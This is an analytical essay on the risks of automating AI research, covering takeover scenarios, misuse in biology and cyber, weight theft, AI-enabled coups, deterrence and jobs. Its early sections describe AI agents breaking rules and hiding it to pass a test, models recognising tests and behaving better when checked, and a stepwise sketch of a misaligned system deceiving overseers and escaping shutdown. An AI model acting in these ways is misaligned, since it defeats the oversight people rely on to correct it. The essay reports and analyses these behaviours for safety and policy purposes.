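People could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. A company might depend on thousands of agents it no longer understands, discover a fault too late, and be unable to remove the agents without stopping its own work. Scribner describes another possibility, in which AI systems can copy themselves and those best at getting money and compute spread the most, much as in natural selection. People could also lose authority gradually as institutions come to rely on AI.

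In a deliberate takeover, a misaligned system has an aim that people would oppose and acts to stop them from correcting it. Even a system that doesn't hate people or value its own survival has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would prevent it from achieving its aim. In Lermen's sketch of how this might develop, the system first deceives its overseers about its abilities and alignment, then obtains money and computing power elsewhere so that no single company can switch it off. Later it interferes with rival AI projects and finally with people's physical ability to stop it. Lermen says that AI systems have already done things resembling individual early steps, mostly in tests. The later steps require much greater hacking skill and robots that can run data centres and power supplies, which is a good reason not to treat the Hugging Face incident as a small version of the whole scenario.

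The incident falls between the two kinds. The agents broke rules knowingly, and some tried to conceal it, but the evidence suggests that they were trying to pass a test rather than escape human control. People may not be able to tell the difference from outside, since a system aiming for a high score and a system with a hidden long-term aim would both behave well when they expect to be checked. Pachocki also expects that an agent trained to do harm for its operator may go beyond what the operator intended, which would make it a case of both misuse and misalignment.

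Careful testing should reveal many accidental faults, but a system that recognises a test can pass it without being safe. Lermen reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, but tools that examined its internal activity found signs of such awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed those signs, misconduct increased modestly. So the tests had made the model look a little better than it was, and someone reading only the transcripts would have missed most of the awareness that contributed to this.

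Researchers may also disagree about how to interpret a model's reasoning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, describes a private shorthand that spreads through one model's reasoning during training. It uses words such as "watchers" and "vantage", whose meanings change with the context. Schoen's best guess is that these words work like a person's notes to self and aren't an attempt to hide anything. But they make it hard to convince a sceptic that a passage shows misalignment rather than confusion, and a company under pressure to continue would have a motive to read it as confusion.

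None of this makes a deliberate takeover the expected result. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, says the arguments for a takeover show that the danger is plausible, but that each has significant holes as proof that it will happen by default. Evidence that models lie or cheat in particular situations doesn't fill those holes, because a takeover would require an aim that persists across situations. Still, a company deciding whether to let an AI build its own successor needs more than a lack of proof that the system is dangerous.

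### Whether AI could solve alignment first

The best answer to these fears is that AI can do alignment research too, and may do it faster than people. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project have already outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem. Pachocki notes that alignment has often advanced together with AI in general. For example, reading a model's chain of thought became possible only when models learned to reason in text. OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment. If that succeeded, a fast takeoff would speed up alignment research along with AI capabilities.

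People could also work up to aligning a superintelligent system in small steps, first aligning a model slightly more capable than today's and then using it to help align the next. The plan is attractive because each step resembles something researchers can already attempt. But a mistake at one step affects everything built on it, so the plan depends on how well people check each model before using it to align the next.

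Those checks are hard because someone must be able to tell whether a proposed solution is right. In capability research, a score is often enough to show this. Lermen gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty is harder to test than programming because a model can fake it for as long as it can predict the test, while a program that doesn't work is soon found out. Some questions in alignment have no score at all. For example, if two people with authority over a system give it conflicting instructions in an emergency, researchers have to decide what the system should do before they can measure whether it does it.

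Another AI system, the obvious candidate to judge the work, might approve a bad solution if it is itself misaligned, so people would need a trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. According to a comment in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, this risk is easy to miss if people ask only whether models are capable enough. Similar models will make similar errors on questions of judgement throughout the research process, and nothing independent will correct them.

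That argument is strong against a process with no people in it, but weaker if people keep some independent tests. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and AI could make checking easier still by breaking a long argument into parts that a person can follow. People could also secretly plant a fault in a model and reject any proposed method that fails to find it. A method that passed would have earned some trust, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in training, and much easier than one that a capable system was trying to conceal.

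Such tests take human time, so Amdahl's law applies again. If people must do a fifth of alignment research because only they can judge the results, that research can never go more than five times as fast as it does now. Capability research that a program can score has no such limit, although it still needs compute. Automated alignment research could therefore make several years of progress in one year and still fall behind the systems it is meant to make safe, unless developers hold those systems back until the checks are done.

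## Misuse and theft when attacks outpace defences

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks is still dangerous if the user wants to do harm. AI also helps defenders, but they and attackers do different kinds of work, and AI doesn't speed up every kind equally. Defence relies heavily on human and institutional processes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automated research could accelerate AI without similarly accelerating crucial processes of this kind.

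### How equal help can favour the attacker

Suppose an attack takes 10 months to develop. Defenders start at the same time and need 4 months to design a defence and 8 months to deploy it. The attack is ready after 10 months and the defence after 12, so people are exposed for 2 months. If AI makes both development and design ten times as fast but deployment still takes 8 months, the attack is ready after 1 month and the defence after 8.4, so people are exposed for 7.4 months.

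If a is the time to develop the attack, d the time to design the defence, m the time to deploy it and s the speed-up, then

exposed period = m − (a − d)/s

At the old pace, the defenders' design was ready 6 months before the attack, which offset most of the 8 months they needed to deploy it. At the new pace, the design is ready only 0.6 months before the attack. With infinitely fast AI, the exposed period would be the full 8 months.

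The outcome depends on which kinds of work speed up and whether developing the attack takes longer than designing the defence.

| Assumption | Exposed period at the old pace | Exposed period with a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2 months | 7.4 months |
| The attack takes 4 months to develop and the defence 10 to design | 14 months | 8.6 months |
| Six of the attacker's 10 months are physical work that AI doesn't speed up | 2 months | 2 months |
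| Deployment also becomes ten times as fast | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| Defenders start four months before the attacker | None | 3.4 months |

A faster pace also brings more attacks. If the attacker in the first row started a new attack as soon as the last one was ready, it would have a new one every month instead of every ten months. Defenders would face an average of 7.4 unblocked attacks at a time, compared with 0.2 at the slower pace. The average would be higher if they couldn't deploy all the countermeasures in parallel.

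### Biology

Biology is the clearest case of defences being slow to deploy. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

A 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five differences it found between the two sides. Four favour attackers:

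- Diseases spread faster than people can develop and distribute treatments.
- Causing harm costs far less than preparing for it.
- Attackers can choose one threat, while defenders must prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail repeatedly, while a single defensive failure could be catastrophic.

Defenders have more money, better facilities and easier access to scientific knowledge than attackers. AI could erode this advantage by making expertise easier to obtain, and faster AI progress would leave defenders less time to respond.

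The list doesn't show how large the attacker's advantage is, and attackers also have slow physical work to do. They need materials and access to a laboratory, and better advice from AI can't supply either. In the table's third row, this physical work stops the exposed period from growing. Protecting these physical barriers is therefore one of the most useful things a government can do.

RAND's August 2026 report on AI and biosecurity recommends nine measures that reinforce one another. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures restrict access to dangerous information and materials, monitor for early signs of misuse, and deter people from attempting it. The lead author, Steph Guerra, said "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra acknowledged that biological data is open because it helps to save lives, and suggested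 giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the most sensitive datasets.

Some defences can be in place before anyone knows what the threat will be. Turner mentions air and surface disinfection and rapid diagnostics, which work against many diseases. People in a building that already has clean air don't have to wait 8 months for that protection. But installing such equipment across a country takes years, so a government that waited for a fast takeoff to begin would probably be too late.

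### Finding software flaws

Defending computers doesn't require factories, as making vaccines does, and Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In a September 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but warned policymakers not to assume that this would last.

Theory also offers a reason for optimism. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models to show that growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. The attacker can exploit the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average, there are 9 of these if each side finds 10% of the flaws, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about one at 99%.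 AI that lets both sides find nearly every flaw should therefore favour the defender.

This calculation assumes that the program stays the same and that defenders fix every flaw they find. Real software keeps changing, and each new version can add flaws. Fixing flaws has also turned out to be much slower than finding them.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Finding flaws used to limit progress in software security, but Anthropic says the limit is now how fast people can verify, report and fix them.

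The problem is easiest to see in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as rated. By the time of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because most of the reports were recent.

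The numbers looked worse in November, when Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings of all severities and marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The record had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes. Some reports were also poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

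These figures don't show how much software Glasswing has made safer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the record covers only open-source software, so it misses flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Anthropic also says it probably undercounts fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of fixes in the May update strange, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called the company's refusal to release details "a big problem". But Anthropic and VulnCheck, a security company that criticises the project, agree that flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed.

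The large number of flaws being found doesn't seem to have caused a wave of attacks so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and identified only two that attackers had exploited.

### Installing the fix

A security fix protects only the people who install it, and once it is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. This used to take scarce expertise. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download and run, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to the research, which is listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

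Many organisations are slow to install security updates. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying them within two weeks. They use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that invest little in security and depend on old software.

Organisations with weak defences have been safer than those defences would suggest, because skilled attackers are scarce and choose more profitable targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs $5,000 in skilled labour and brings in $1,000 on average, so a criminal has no financial reason to attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's security is no worse.

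Attackers usually still have to complete several steps after they get in, and defenders may notice any of them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update, lists this as one of the defenders' advantages. Detailed activity logs and a second login check also help until a fix is in place, but organisations that are slow to install updates are often slow to adopt these ordinary precautions too.

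### Stealing a model that can do research

A model's weights are the connection strengths set during training. Anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. A thief can also remove the model's safeguards and avoid the developer's monitoring.

Someone who steals a model's weights today gets a capable model but still needs researchers to build a better one. If a model could do all of AI research, the thief could use copies of it as the researchers. If OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, a thief with 1% of that compute could run the equivalent of 200,000. The value of the theft would depend heavily on how many chips the thief had, so the weights would be most valuable to states and large companies.

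Research methods may be even more valuable to a thief than model weights. Stolen weights become outdated as the original developer builds better models, and in a fast takeoff that could happen within weeks unless the thief also used the weights for research. A better training method improves whatever the thief builds next. It may also be short enough for an employee to remember, in which case controls on copying large files wouldn't prevent the theft.

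A rival company might want the methods most, while criminals might prefer the model weights, which they could use for attacks or sell. Governments have reasons to want both. Outside hackers or employees with legitimate access could steal either, and an AI system acting outside its limits could also copy itself.

There is little public evidence about how well AI companies could withstand a determined thief. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own agents broke into parts of the company's research systems. This shows weaknesses against an attacker already inside the company, but not how easily an outsider could get in or steal the model weights.

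Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some work with automated researchers to be done on isolated networks, such as ones with no connection to the outside. This would make theft harder and help contain the AI systems. But it would slow research that relies on outside data and software, so companies in a race would be reluctant to do it alone. Physical safeguards can also take years to establish, and what they protect could become many times more valuable within months.

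### How quickly open models catch up

Other developers can also reach the same abilities without stealing anything. They can hire people who know the methods, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers of open-weight models then publish the weights for anyone to download.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimated lag in computer security is somewhat longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two leading open models and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

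Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks. Open models could do well on familiar tests and still be further behind on new problems.

The lag, whatever its length, gives defenders time to prepare before a new ability becomes available without its original safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor its users, and others can remove its safeguards. Those safeguards may also be weaker to begin with. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it was compared with.

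Full automation could shorten or lengthen the lag. If open developers automated their research equally well and everyone moved ten times as fast, the four-month lag would shrink to about 12 days. If it stayed at four months, defenders would have as long as they do now, but would have to prepare for as much progress as currently takes 40 months. Open developers might also fall further behind because they have less compute, which would give defenders more time but leave the strongest systems with fewer companies.

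Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. In the same article, Papadatos, who criticises releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

### What defenders can do with early access

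Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before everyone else. For example, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier release had fixed 22 found with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla controls Firefox's code and can send updates directly to its users. Companies that fix their own code have a similar advantage. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. If deployment in the opening example took a week instead of 8 months, the faster defence would be ready before the attack even without a head start.

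Early access helps much less when someone else has to write or install the fix. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers took about two weeks to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so a delay of that length leaves almost no time to install the fix. In biology, even several months of early access might be enough to design a good vaccine but not to make enough doses.

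The defenders' head start also depends on keeping the model away from attackers. If someone steals the weights on the day defenders get access, both sides start together, and the defenders still have to deploy their fixes.

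## How a lead in AI could upset the balance of power

A head start in AI gives defenders time to repair their software, but a company or government can also use it to overpower others. Automated research would make each month of a head start more valuable, because the leader would get more done.

### How a three-month lead grows

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another and both move at the same pace. The leader then automates all its research and goes ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the earlier pace, so the gap has grown from three months of work to 30.

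The result depends on how soon the rival speeds up too. If g is the lead at the start, s the speed-up and d the delay before the rival gets the same speed-up, then

gap = g + (s − 1) × d

The gap here is in months of progress at the earlier pace.

| When the rival also becomes ten times as fast | Gap six months after the leader's speed-up |
|---|---|
| On the same day | 3 months |
| One month later | 12 months |
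| Three months later | 30 months |
| Not within the six months | 57 months |

The 30-month figure therefore assumes that the rival has to work out full automation on its own. If a departing employee brought the rival the leader's methods after a month, the gap would be 12 months.

The formula also assumes that both end up at the same pace. A rival with fewer chips might become only five times as fast, and the gap would grow by another five months every month. But if the leader runs out of easy improvements and slows down first, the rival will close most of the gap. The leader would then have a limited time to use its advantage.

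In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarises how a lead in AI research might become power over others. The leader uses its AI to build better AI, improve its hacking and cyber defences, plan military operations and speed up weapons research. Together these might give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough strength to prevail even over nuclear-armed opponents. Chan and colleagues expect checks within companies and governments to erode, because these work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else.

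### Inside a company

The people who run an AI company need their staff to carry out their decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because the company couldn't do its research without them. As this case shows, employees don't always use this power to strengthen oversight.

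Full automation would weaken employees' threat to quit and reduce the number of people who could report wrongdoing. If each person who knew about a dangerous project had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be nearly 100% with 1,000 people but only about 18% with 20.

Fewer insiders would make it easier to use the strongest systems in secret. In 2025, researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Secrecy hurt a company's valuation, which depended on investors believing that it had a technical edge. But Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, expected the incentive to change once internal systems did most of the research. Keeping the best model private would then protect the company's lead, free chips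 that would otherwise serve customers, and stop rivals from training their own models on its answers.

A company would still need revenue to pay for those chips, so it might sell an older model and keep the best one for research. If AI progress were ten times faster than before, a six-month lead over public models would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. Chan and colleagues warn that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. They also suggest that a company could exploit its secret access by having the system work out how to persuade particular decision-makers.

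Who formally controls a laboratory matters more when its staff can do less to resist. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose future trustees themselves.

This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to slow down against its shareholders' wishes, but it also leaves very few people in charge. The trust can change the board if it disapproves of what the company is doing, but it first has to know what the company is doing. Today it could hear from hundreds of researchers. If AI did the research, the trustees might depend for information on the executives they are meant to check, or on the company's own AI systems.

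### Inside a country

Governments also depend on large numbers of people who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, officials and technical staff. Coups can fail when enough of them refuse to cooperate.
2. AI systems could eventually do the work of those people, including the work of armed forces.
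3. AI systems may lack a soldier's or official's reasons to refuse. A head of state could openly order military systems to obey the head of state alone. Someone at an AI company could also secretly train a model to serve one person, and that model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
4. A fast takeoff could leave the strongest AI with a handful of people. They could use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons, while anyone who might stop them had weaker systems.

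A plot to seize power wouldn't need all of these elements. An elected leader with obedient military AI systems might not need them to be secretly loyal, and a company executive to whom the army's AI systems were secretly loyal might not need the support of most generals. Because different combinations could be enough, the argument is harder to dismiss than a single detailed scenario.

The second step is the furthest from happening, because people still operate most weapons and staff most government offices, and governments usually take years to replace equipment. Chan and colleagues also expect the automation of state functions to make seizing power easier only in the longer run. The third step requires more control over models than developers have now. They can't guarantee that a model will keep the aims they openly give it, so a plotter could hardly be sure that a hidden loyalty would survive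 many generations of training and testing. But automated research might solve that problem for everyone, including the plotter. If no person read the training code, the plotter would also have fewer colleagues to deceive.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders search the models for secret loyalties, and give several parts of government access to the same AI abilities. Shared access would directly address the fourth step, because a court or legislature with equally good AI would be much harder to outmanoeuvre.

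### Why a state might strike first

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger has a reason to act while it still can. The rival could promise not to abuse its strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. A fast takeoff would make the problem worse, because the shift in power would be larger and the weaker state would have less time to decide.

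Hendrycks and Khoja defend a proposal from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. The paper predicts that states will sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner dominance. They might covertly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, destroy a data centre. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side holds back because the other could answer a nuclear attack with its own.

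Under MAIM, a state would act pre-emptively when it saw a dangerous project, rather than retaliate after an attack as under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter fully automated AI research. They propose that states agree on graduated responses, discuss their red lines, let one another verify what happens in data centres, and avoid protecting those centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

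The hardest part of deterrence may be seeing the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this objection, and METR's work at Anthropic supports it. METR had eleven weeks and the company's cooperation, and still wouldn't have been surprised if progress had sped up by as little as 1.3 times or as much as three times. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might strike a project that was nowhere near full automation or miss one that had already reached it.

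Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how much time a rival would have. David Abecassis has argued that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections. Chan's worked example, in which progress takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast, supports their answer. But to outsiders, much of that period would look like ordinary rapid progress.

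In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat is credible, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with much less than that. They argue that security at most laboratories is lax, that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that states could block the chip supply chain for months or years. This is a good answer while those weaknesses last, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

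Even a credible threat to destroy its AI project might not stop a determined government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue. This objection is weaker if rivals threaten only fully automated research rather than all advanced AI, because a state can then comply and keep the rest of its programme. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that this kind of deterrence would slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

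Hendrycks and Khoja say that many critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They are right that states would be tempted to sabotage one another even if no one had named the practice. But Mazarr worries that making sabotage official policy would commit both sides to starting a war over ambiguous evidence, creating what he and two RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in an earlier essay. He would have both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to damage, partly by hiding, dispersing and defending data centres. MAIM's supporters could see these protections for data centres as a provocation.

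Whether a lead in AI would give states reason to strike first depends largely on the speed of the takeoff. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance and a state has little reason to strike first. But an intelligence explosion could fit most of those steps into a year or two, and Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden shift might act on that belief even if it were wrong.

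### The United States, China and chips

The United States and China, the two most likely opponents, have very different amounts of compute. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site has about as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even if the Chinese site's capacity were at the top of the interval, Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much.

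Chip production points the same way as the comparison of two sites, which can't by itself measure the gap between two countries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of usable high-speed memory to ease, with Nvidia's lead shrinking from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

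Chinese companies have made up for part of the shortage by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that this rented capacity is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Huawei site.

A few weeks later, the United States moved to close this route with a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also adds licence requirements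 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. The effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and how well it can tell who is using a data centre.

Full automation of AI research would make a shortage of chips more serious. A company with few chips can now compensate with excellent researchers, and the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the leading closed ones by only months. If the researchers were copies of an AI system, a company with a fourteenth of the chips would have roughly a fourteenth of the researchers and of the capacity for experiments. Researchers at the company with more chips would duplicate some of each other's work, which would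 reduce the smaller company's disadvantage but not remove it.

A wider gap could also make sabotage more attractive to the state behind. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Export controls might therefore both extend the American lead and give rivals a stronger motive to attack. There is little sign of this yet, since Mazarr finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

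### Obstacles to dominance

AI methods may spread too fast for anyone to build a large lead. Employees change jobs, companies publish papers, and rivals learn a lot just from seeing that something is possible. This spread would help preserve the balance of power, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

The time needed for physical work also limits a lead. Suppose a weapon takes two years to design and three to build. With research ten times as fast, the leader finishes the design in under two and a half months but still needs three years to build the weapon. A rival that automates its research three months after the leader can finish its own weapon three months later, provided it can build as quickly. The leader does 30 months' worth of research in those three months, yet it has the weapon to itself for only three months. Mazarr adds that in fields such as biology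 and strategic decision-making, cause and effect may be too complicated for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains.

Hacking and persuasion don't need factories, so a lead in AI could turn into power much sooner through them than through weapons. The leader might also use those three years to sabotage the rival's construction by hacking. The danger of an early advantage in hacking therefore goes beyond its direct damage, because it could also protect an advantage in weapons that takes longer to build.

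Chan and colleagues note that progress in technologies that make attacks harder could improve stability. Nuclear deterrence already lets a weaker state resist a stronger one. If a country has 200 warheads and an attacker can destroy or intercept 99% of them, two still get through, and the attacker can't rehearse the attack to be sure of even that result. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could eventually overcome this obstacle, for example through better missile defences. A near-perfect missile shield would protect a country's people, but it would also let their government attack others without fear of retaliation.

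## Jobs and income if human labour is no longer needed

Most people live on what they earn from work. If AI systems can do all of AI research, they can probably learn many other jobs too. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to carry over to the rest of science, and thinks capable robots might follow quickly.

### How automation would spread

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. It happens mainly on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it gives a company a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's. Few occupations share all these features. Customer service is an early candidate for automation because it is digital and fairly easy to score, while nursing is partly physical and much of its value is hard to measure.

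*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for easily measured tasks will fall quickly towards the cost of compute, even if the tasks are difficult and require long training. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any work people can.) Jobs where the work is hard to check should last longer. But the paper also predicts that competition will push companies to use AI without adequate checks, so being hard to check protects a job only where the employer has to pay for the AI's mistakes.

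### The labour market in late 2026

US unemployment fell to a low 4.0% in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Hourly pay had risen 3% over the year and prices 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

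*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies attribute to AI, including about 1,200 in October. The total is roughly one in 800 members of the US labour force over three and a half years, and October was well below the monthly average of about 5,000. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the total with 319,000 extra construction jobs building data centres. These jobs outnumber the layoffs, but a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and many of the jobs will last only as long as the building boom.

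The layoff count could be too high or too low. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and Wilkins notes little evidence so far of productivity gains in ordinary workplaces. But the count misses people whom companies never hire. Early-career technology workers have a higher unemployment rate than the technology industry as a whole, and Goldman sees effects spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Losing a job also seems to do more harm in the affected fields. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer, and that workers aged 35 and over are worst hit.

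The damage so far is real but narrow. We can infer little from it about what would happen after full automation, because AI in 2026 still mostly helps people at work rather than replacing them.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often use the principle of comparative advantage, which dates back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, to answer the fear that machines will take every job. Two parties can both gain from dividing up the work, even if one is better at all of it. The better one still has limited time or, if it is an AI, limited chips, and gains most by using them where its lead is greatest.

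Suppose an AI running on one chip can fix 100 software bugs or translate 10 documents in an hour, while a person can fix one bug or translate one document. Each document the AI translates means 10 fewer bugs fixed, but each document the person translates means only one fewer. The AI should therefore fix bugs and the person should translate.

Now suppose it costs $2 to rent the chip for an hour. The AI can translate a document for 20 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than that. The person earns 20 cents an hour, which is ten times the 2 cents they would get for fixing bugs. Comparative advantage guarantees that the person can do something useful, but not that it pays enough to buy food.

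The example follows a general rule:

highest wage = compute needed to replace an hour of the work × price of compute

| Job (invented figures) | Chip-hours needed to replace an hour of work | Highest hourly wage at $2 per chip-hour | Highest hourly wage at $0.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating documents | 0.1 | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| Managing a building site | 10 | $20 | $5 |
| Diagnosing rare illnesses | 50 | $100 | $25 |

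A person can still earn a good living after AI learns to do their job, as long as the AI needs a lot of expensive compute to do it.

### Restrepo's result

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns this rule into a result about the whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that AI can do every valuable kind of work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy, food and science, and "supplementary" if it can, as perhaps with hospitality and the arts. The argument then runs as follows:

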